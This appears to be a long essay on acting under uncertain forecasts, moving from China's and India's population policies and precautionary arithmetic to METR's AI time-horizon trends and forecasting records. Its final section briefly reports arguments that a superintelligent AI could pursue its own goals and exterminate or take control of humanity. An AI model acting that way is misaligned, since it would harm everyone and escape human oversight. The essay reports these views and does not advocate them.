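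By the mid-1990s, women in the visited villages had fewer children, were better nourished and earned more than women in the comparison villages, and fewer of their children had died. These gains can't all be credited to contraception, because the organisers had assigned whole blocks of neighbouring villages instead of choosing villages at random, and they later added vaccinations and care for mothers. Birth rates in the comparison villages also fell a great deal. But the programme had lowered births quickly without quotas or penalties, whereas India's government had used both and failed to do so.

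Officials also made mistakes by dismissing population growth. In 1957 Mao wanted a ten-year programme to spread birth control. A year later, when he expected the Great Leap Forward to solve China's food problems, he said that a population of more than a billion would be no trouble. The Leap instead caused a famine that killed tens of millions. In 1965 Mao complained to the American journalist Edgar Snow that too few people in the countryside used contraceptives. China's population grew from 600 million in 1954 to about 900 million twenty years later. If rural women had been able to get contraceptives in the 1950s, the leaders of 1979 would have faced slower growth and had a weaker excuse for compulsion.

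## How to act on a forecast that may be wrong

Chinese leaders did harm both when they dismissed population growth and when they tried to stop it by force. Like any government that receives an alarming forecast, they had to choose before anyone could know whether it was right. One way to choose is to compare the cost of acting with the losses that acting would prevent, allowing for the chance that the forecast is wrong.

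### The threshold for acting

Let L be the loss if the harm happens, p the probability that it happens, and s the share of the loss that an action would prevent. On average the action saves p × L × s. If it costs C, it pays when

p × L × s > C

so the probability has to be higher than C / (L × s).

Suppose a famine would cause a loss of 100, measured in the same units as the cost of preventing it, and each response in the table would halve that loss on its own. Each response then saves 50 if the famine comes and nothing if it doesn't.

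| Response | Cost | Lowest probability at which it pays (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme on better seed | 1 | 2 |
| Voluntary clinics and schools | 10 | 20 |
| Compulsory limit on births | 40 | 80 |

Whether a forecast is good enough to act on depends on the action. A minister who thinks the famine is 30 percent likely has good reason to pay for research or clinics, but not to impose the limit.

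The compulsory limit is harder to justify once the government has taken a cheaper measure. If research has already halved the loss to 50, a limit that halves what remains saves only 25, which is less than its cost even if the famine is certain. Officials who call a harsh policy the only way out are comparing it with doing nothing, which makes the policy look best.

The share s of the loss that a policy prevents also matters as much as the probability. India's sterilisation campaign cut the country's yearly population increase by about 6 percent. A policy that prevented 6 percent of a loss of 100 would save at most 6, so it would not be worth a cost of 40 at any probability. Crookes's appeal to the chemists resembles the research programme because it cost little and was good advice even though his date was wrong.

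*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, gives enough figures to apply the rule to a real decision. In January 1976 twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one of them died. The virus resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could halve a loss of that size, it was worth its cost when the probability of a pandemic was above 7 percent. The programme reached only 40 million of 200 million Americans, and if it could prevent only a fifth of the loss, the probability had to be above 17 percent.

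No epidemic came, and some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease and died. Hansen and Tickner still think Ford's choice was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. The threshold supports their view if the only alternative was to do nothing.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule treats the cost as a single payment, but a government can stop many policies partway. Suppose the cost of 40 is spread over ten years at 4 a year, and the harvests of the first two years show whether a famine is coming. The government then spends 8 for certain and the other 32 only if it needs to, so the policy is worth its cost when 50p exceeds 8 + 32p, which means when p is above 44 percent instead of 80 percent. Clinics and subsidies can work this way, but a sterilisation campaign can't, because stopping it doesn't reverse the sterilisations already done.

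Irreversible harms favour acting early, because waiting, like acting, can have permanent effects. An extinct species doesn't return, and much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries.

Waiting for information is sometimes better even when the rule favours action. Suppose the famine is 50 percent likely, and irrigation that costs 20 would prevent half the loss, or 50. The threshold is 40 percent, so the rule favours building now, with an expected gain of 5. But if the government could learn within a year whether the famine is coming, and irrigation built then would still prevent a loss of 45, waiting would be better. The government would spend the 20 only if the famine were coming, so its expected gain would be half of 25, or 12.5. Waiting is better if late irrigation would prevent a loss of more than 30.

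A member of the committee advising on the 1976 vaccine similarly proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. According to some experts whom Hansen and Tickner cite, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues considered it during a break and rejected it because people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. But stored vaccine would have harmed nobody when the epidemic failed to appear, so the committee should at least have estimated how much protection people would lose by waiting.

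False alarms also reduce trust. Suppose a false public warning makes people slower to heed a later, true one, and the resulting loss is 5. The research programme is then worth funding only if the forecast has more than about an 11 percent chance of being right, instead of 2 percent (50p has to exceed 1 + 5 × (1 − p)). Because this loss comes from the warning, a government can avoid most of it by funding plant breeders without publicly predicting mass starvation.

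The rule is least useful when the probability is tiny, the loss enormous and the model unreliable. In the units of the famine example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion would justify spending 500 to halve the loss, more than twelve times the cost of the compulsory limit. But forecasters can't estimate such small probabilities well. Hansen and Tickner cite the Rasmussen report of 1975, which put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With about 70 American reactors running, that implies between one accident every four years and one every 350 years.

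Limiting births could also cause an equally unlikely disaster, by preventing the birth of the one person who would have stopped a pandemic. This takes Simon's argument for human ingenuity to an extreme. If the answer depends on which far-fetched story someone thought of first, the calculation doesn't help. The 2 percent threshold doesn't have this problem. If a forecaster puts the chance of a famine at 10 percent and that estimate is four times too high, the research is still worth funding.

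### How often alarms prove false

Someone who distrusts the model behind a forecast can estimate p from the record of similar warnings. Two groups of researchers have compiled such records and reached nearly opposite results.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The totals below come from the verdicts on all the cases, as listed in Hansen and Tickner's chapter.

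| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| The critics overlooked other risks of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
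| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Of the 32 cases with a clear answer, 28 (88 percent) were real. If all the uncertain cases proved harmless, the share would fall to 28 out of 64, or 44 percent. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that uncertain risks were called real too quickly, for example when regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates were treated as true values. The list does put monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, among the real risks.

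Green and Armstrong, whose review of forecasting studies favoured simple methods, studied what usually follows warnings like those about climate change. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) describes a search of the literature and a request to experts for similar cases, which produced 71 proposals. The researchers kept the 26 that met three conditions: people had forecast a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and there had been calls for strong action. They rated all 26 forecasts as wrong. Governments had acted in 23 cases and, by the researchers' own rating, did harm in 20. The list in *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) includes Malthus, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*.

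Their verdict on those three is mostly fair, but several others are indefensible. They write that no scientific evidence shows that lead from car exhausts did harm, although lead damages children's brains, and children's blood lead fell steeply after countries took it out of petrol. Six of the alarms they call false are real risks on Hansen and Tickner's list: acid rain, the ozone hole, DDT, household radon, mercury in fish and second-hand smoke. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had worked on radon, liked the study's general idea but disputed its ratings. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he points out that the study's code for radon implies that radon saves lives, while most experts think it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

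How each group chose its cases strongly influenced its result. Green and Armstrong asked for earlier "alarms", a word people seldom use for a warning that came true. Hansen and Tickner took their cases from people who already thought the alarms were false, which should have produced many false alarms, but they required strong evidence of safety before agreeing that an alarm was false. Neither list is a fair sample of warnings in general, and Hansen and Tickner's has no population forecasts. The closest case is one of their four false alarms, in which the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a leaf disease to ruin the harvest again. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

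Even the most pessimistic record can justify some action. If Green and Armstrong's ratings are all correct, the record is 26 failures out of 26. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The estimated probability of success is then 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent, which is far too low to justify the compulsory limit but high enough to justify the research programme. On Hansen and Tickner's figures, the research is justified at both 44 and 88 percent, and the limit only at 88.

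In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) nevertheless used the list of past alarms to argue that the government should stop funding climate research altogether. That list contains no information about the effects of carbon dioxide. Their argument also shows how false alarms reduce trust, since it used Ehrlich's failures against climate scientists. Green and Armstrong's own forecast was that world temperature would stay within half a degree Celsius of its 2013 level for a century, but 2024 was already more than half a degree warmer than 2013.

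### Testing a policy against many futures

The research programme is worth its cost on either group's figures. Some planners deliberately look for policies like this when they face deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They name *The Limits to Growth* among the failed predictions that had discouraged governments from thinking more than a few years ahead. They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a wide range of futures, rather than what the future will bring.

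The method is now called robust decision making. As Lempert and Popper describe it, planners propose a strategy, and a computer runs it through a model many times, changing the uncertain assumptions each time, to find the conditions in which it does badly. The planners then change the strategy and test it again. Lempert (2015) recommends looking for strategies that are robust instead of optimal and that adapt as new information arrives.

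In a simple example, a government fears a grain shortage and faces three possible futures. Irrigation costs 20 and prevents 80 percent of any loss. Seed research costs 2 and halves the loss from a mild shortage. A government that starts with research can add irrigation if harvests fall badly, but the two together then prevent only 70 percent of the loss because the irrigation comes late. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including the losses it fails to prevent. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the same future.

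| Plan | Harvests keep up | Mild shortage (loss of 30) | Severe shortage (loss of 100) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Build irrigation now | 20 | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| Research now, irrigation only if harvests slip badly | 2 | 17 | 52 | 12 |

Someone sure of a severe shortage would build at once, and someone sure of good harvests would do nothing. The adaptive plan is never more than 12 worse than the best choice, so a government could adopt it while its advisers still disagreed about the forecast. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, suggest a similar device for climate policy, a "safety valve" that keeps emission cuts from becoming too expensive.

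The result depends on which futures the planners include. Suppose they add a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. With the same percentages, building now would cost 220 in that future and the adaptive plan 322. The adaptive plan's largest regret rises to 102, which makes building now the safer choice. Planners who leave the catastrophe out have judged it too unlikely to matter, so they are still using probabilities, but less openly. They also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined or that their model can't represent. A planner who used World3 this way would find policies that are robust only in worlds without continuing technological progress.

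The title of RAND's later summary, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), overstates what the method can do. The 52 in the table is itself a prediction of what would happen if harvests failed and the government built late. The National Academies' *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005) makes the same point about policies that adapt as evidence arrives. Unless officials forecast the likely results of each option, changing course may easily make matters worse.

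### Numbers and disputes about values

All these calculations put different harms on one scale. The first table gives the compulsory limit on births a harm of 40, and a reader might reasonably ask who chose that number and whether any of the women concerned would have agreed with it.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris" in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She argues that they concentrate on what experts already know, which makes the experts overconfident. They also "tend to pre-empt political discussion", because people who can't express an objection in the experts' terms struggle to get a hearing. And when experts learn from a failure, they tend to keep their original assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, have refined their tests of single chemicals, although people are normally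 exposed to many at once.

This criticism applies well to the projection behind China's one-child policy, because Song's calculation left out what families wanted. Jasanoff proposes that governments also examine how experts have framed a problem, who is most vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people will learn from the results. In India in 1976, an official who asked these questions would have had to consider whether the problem was too many births or too little income, and why the poorest men had most of the sterilizations.

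Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts that more research would end such disputes. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that nature is complicated enough for every side to find sound facts in its favor. He adds in American Scientist that particular disciplines tend to suit particular values. For example, the biologist Ehrlich could point to damaged ecosystems and the economist Simon to falling metal prices, and both were right about their facts. Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about the values hidden behind their science. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) applies both arguments to forecasts about population, climate and AI, and concludes that no side's forecasts ever settle a political dispute.

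That conclusion is too strong. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. In 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause, governments agreed to phase most of them out. Numbers can also help a policy's opponents. Supporters of a two-child limit in China also had a projection that supported their case, but they lost because the party leadership could decide which projections to follow. World3's public equations likewise helped its critics.

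*The Contours of Ignorance*, a reply to Jasanoff in Boston Review, argues that it is better for experts to produce knowledge that is accountable to everyone than to become humble after that knowledge has failed in foreseeable ways. For a threshold calculation, this could mean publishing the inputs along with the verdict. If an adviser writes that a birth limit is worthwhile when the forecast is more than 80 percent likely to be right, assuming its harm to families counts as 40, opponents can answer that 40 is far too low, or that no government should make such a trade at all.

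People with different values disagree about whether forced sterilisation is acceptable to prevent a famine, and no projection can settle that. But India's officials also faced factual questions in 1976 about whether a famine was coming and whether the operations would prevent it. Harvests had already improved a great deal, and the campaign would barely slow population growth, so even someone willing to use force had no good reason to support it.

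## Extending trend lines in AI capability

India's officials in 1976 could have checked their fear of famine against ten years of harvests. People deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) have a shorter record. Its best-known part is a chart that METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses to track the length of tasks AI models can complete. The argument about how far to extend the chart's trend line closely resembles the one about population curves.

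### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR starts with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a program can check. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers fit a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

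p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the agent completes 77 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes or shorter.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so an engineer who already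 knew the project would usually be faster.

### From one hour to 27

METR plotted the horizons of leading models released since 2019 on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and the points lay close to a straight line. That is exponential growth, and the doubling time was about seven months. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the line by 20 months, to November 2026, gives

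1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

The actual figure was much higher. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The trend had been speeding up for some time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The choice of rate makes a large difference, as the table shows. A month of work is about 167 hours.

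| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026, starting from 1 hour in March 2025 | Date of month-long tasks, starting from 27 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | June 2028 |
| 135 days | 23 hours | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | September 2027 |

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growing tenfold every year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated that rate, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but the post predicted that these rapid increases would stop once it was a large part. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

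The one-hour and 27-hour estimates, however, come from different tests. METR (2026) reported that a revision in January raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates for the same AI models changed, mainly because the tasks had changed and results vary by chance. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four. By May the best models were solving so many of the longest tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks added in November are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

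*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives some idea of how much such differences matter. It found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Doubling every horizon doesn't change how fast horizons grow, but an error in only the newest figure would matter more. If the new tasks had inflated the 27 hours by a factor of 2.3, the true figure would be about 12 hours, still well above 7. So the seven-month trend was probably too slow, though the 27-hour figure is imprecise.

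If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and METR has understated the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fitted a sigmoid. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had already passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which a sigmoid slows. METR had rejected a sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing, and a sigmoid fitted only to early growth can have almost any ceiling.

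METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by 10 percent counts the same for a model with a horizon of seconds as for one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. Missing by 10 percent then adds very little error for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, and much more for GPT-5, whose horizon is more than two hours, so the last few models largely determine the curve. By this measure, the average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. But METR didn't choose its exponential to minimise that error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

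They also offered an explanation, which a fitted curve alone doesn't provide. They treated an AI model's ability as a product:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which developers began doing on a large scale in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. Base ability passed its turning point in November 2024, just as reasoning ability began rising quickly, so the product of the two kept growing rapidly. Ge and colleagues proved that when several such sigmoids follow one another at even intervals, their product rises roughly exponentially and then flattens after the last one. They estimate the turning point for reasoning at June 2026. This version stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then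 levels off.

They tested the curves only on the data used to fit them and offered no evidence that the two abilities multiply. But they were careful in their claims, calling continued exponential growth plausible and saying they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

Later models quickly passed the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. These come from the revised tasks, which makes the first two too close to the ceiling to count for much, but 12 hours is far above it. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. (That estimate was 14.5 hours. METR corrected a statistical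 mistake in March.)

The two-sigmoid version lasted longer because it didn't predict a plateau until the summer. It had also failed by November, because METR found horizons still doubling every few months. Its defenders could add a third sigmoid for whatever developers have invented since, and a fourth later. The theory would then fit any amount of exponential growth, because it predicts a plateau only if new techniques stop arriving. That may be true, but Popper thought nobody could predict the arrival of new techniques, and past horizons contain little information about it.

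### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander uses the failed sigmoid as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential must level off eventually, but objects to people who assume it will do so just as they are looking at it. The United Nations has repeatedly made this assumption about falling birth rates, and official energy forecasters have made it about solar power.

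Alexander writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes seven years of rapid progress, so he expects about seven more. He also gives a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years.

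That figure follows from assuming that people are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If 7 years have passed, the whole trend lasts 7/f years. It ends within the next 2 years if 7/f is less than 9, which means f must be greater than 7/9. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22 percent

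By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. That figure is the median, though Alexander says the trend will last that long "on average". The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of the trend lasting an extremely long time.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, as the table shows.

| Starting point | Years until May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (percent) |
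|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 | 12.5 |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22 |
| 2024, when the growth of time horizons sped up | 2 | 50 |

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful. People argue most about a trend once it has become large, expensive or frightening, which may be near its end. The 1960 population formula described about 1,960 years of growth, so Alexander's rule would have given it only a 1 percent chance of failing within 20 years. The growth rate fell below the formula's in the late 1970s. Both this failure and Alexander's examples of the opposite mistake are famous cases, so a proper test would need a random sample of trends, which nobody has collected.

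Extending METR's trend for seven more years also gives strange results. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the 27 hours becomes 270 million hours by late 2033, or about 135,000 years of full-time work. With the old seven-month doubling time, it would be about 55 years of work. Long before horizons reached the larger figure, METR would be unable to measure how long the tasks take a person. Alexander's rule is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI progress to stop this year without giving a reason. It's much weaker support for a forecast that needs the same growth rate to continue for seven years, and it doesn't indicate whether the next change in that rate will be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

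### Whether an hour always means the same thing

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes.

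Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting, mostly for models from around the time of GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into hours, the results almost exactly matched METR's line after rescaling. METR may have measured progress well but expressed it in a misleading unit. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line, and think it would be hard to extend the test much beyond 30 hours. This makes them cautious about the part of the chart that matters most for forecasts, where a new flat stretch could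 exaggerate progress and a steep one could hide it.

A bigger doubt is whether tasks that a program can score resemble people's jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with company data on AI agents doing research work. One extrapolation, based on scores from other benchmarks, gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its agents (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

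Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. Some of the tasks staff give agents may also be impossible. If a tenth are, an agent has to complete 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly than extrapolated.

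Models have also fallen short in other tests of real work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR has warned that its own tasks are cleaner than real work. The trend line is good evidence about well-defined programming problems, but forecasters should expect shorter horizons for research or office work.

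### Running out of text and computing power

None of these curves includes a resource that AI developers could run out of. Forecasts that did include one come closer to Malthus. In the early 2020s some forecasters expected developers of language models to use up the best human-written text by about 2026, because training sets were growing much faster than people were writing. If the largest training set uses 5 percent of the available text and doubles in size every year, it reaches the whole stock in a little over four years. A stock twice as large postpones this by only one year. As with Malthus's harvests, the size of the stock hardly matters, and the conclusion depends on whether progress needs ever more text.

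AI progress did not stall for lack of text, at least up to 2026. Developers don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to know how much of the available text they have used, but progress sped up in the years when text was expected to run short. Reinforcement learning was a large part of the reason, because it lets a model practise on programming or mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The forecasters had good reason to think that text was limited, but people who concluded that progress would stall had left out this substitute.

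The substitute doesn't work everywhere. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other fields might not have sped up as much. A shortage of good training material could therefore still hold AI back in work such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. Alexander says researchers keep finding ways past the limits on data, but he doesn't claim to know how long they can continue.

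The other resource is computing power. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. It compared the computing power needed to train an AI that could transform the economy, estimated partly from the human brain, with the computing power that a developer could afford. The need falls as programmers find better methods, while the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra forecast that the two would meet around 2050. This reverses Malthus's model, because the resource grows faster than the need for it, and the crossing point marks the arrival of the AI instead of a shortage.

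Small errors in the rates matter a great deal in such a model. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten article on Cotra's forecast is subtitled "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." Suppose developers can afford a millionth of what they need. If the gap shrinks threefold a year, it closes in about 12.6 years, and if it shrinks tenfold a year, it closes in 6. Starting with a gap ten times as large adds only one or two years.

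Two years later, Cotra moved the estimate from 2050 to about 2040. Nobody can score the original forecast yet, but progress since then suggests that its date was too late. Computing power may still become a limit, since it takes money and electricity. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in the computing power used for training to slow, and they account for this in their forecasts.

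### How the forecasters scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

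| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
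| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were well above average but still much too low. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

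Todd attributes many of the misses, including several of his own, to uncertainty about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Forecasters put their estimates between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

The boldest forecasters did fairly well by comparison. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, describes AI taking over AI research and rapidly becoming superhuman. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of its pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

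This record favours people who extended the recent trend, but it is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. One event, the speed-up since 2024, made most of the forecasts wrong together, as a single boom decides many overlapping bets on metal prices. The record also covers only eighteen months. The 1960 formula predicted total population well for more than 30 years, so past accuracy doesn't show how long a trend line will stay accurate.

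### From capability to harm

Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects much better than its technical progress. Todd notes that most expected no large effects on national income or employment by now, and that there have been none. Ehrlich, by contrast, forecast population well and famine badly. In both cases the charted quantity was a poor guide to its consequences, because those depended on factors the chart left out.

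The practical importance of an AI model's time horizon depends partly on the consequences of failure. A hospital can't use an agent that gets half its prescriptions wrong, however long the tasks it can complete. Someone trying to break into a computer network may need only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The same model could therefore be too unreliable for a hospital but still dangerous in an attacker's hands.

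Harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it, whether it follows their instructions, and how good the defences are. If the network's owners improve their security so that each attempt works only 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds falls from 88 percent to 18 percent, although the model's capability and its position on METR's chart haven't changed.

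## Whether failed population warnings count against warnings about AI

Some AI researchers warn that AI systems could kill everyone or take control for good, a harm nobody could repair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing started much of this movement, argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would exterminate humanity while pursuing its own goals unless researchers first found a way to match those goals to human ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on that problem at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Hubinger and notes that few people outside a small community take such statements seriously. One reason critics give is that people have heard similar warnings before, from Paul Ehrlich.

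### Who makes the comparison

Recht argues that World3 gave Ehrlich's rough calculations the authority of charts and numbers, and that AI forecasters use charts of rising machine intelligence in the same way. He writes that both groups extend an exponential until it ends in disaster, and that when some of their predictions fail, they point to the ones that came true and to the curve, which is still rising.

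Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Yudkowsky to Ehrlich, arguing that both are fatalists who overlook human ingenuity. It also calls for Yudkowsky to name the latest date at which he would admit to having been wrong. Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates, but the article quotes his remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", which anyone can check in about 2028.

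The psychologist Steven Pinker grouped overpopulation and resource shortages with AI in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. According to *Harvard psychologist*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, he likened the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, which people worried would crash computers at the start of 2000, and said that false alarms weaken people's sense of urgency about real threats.

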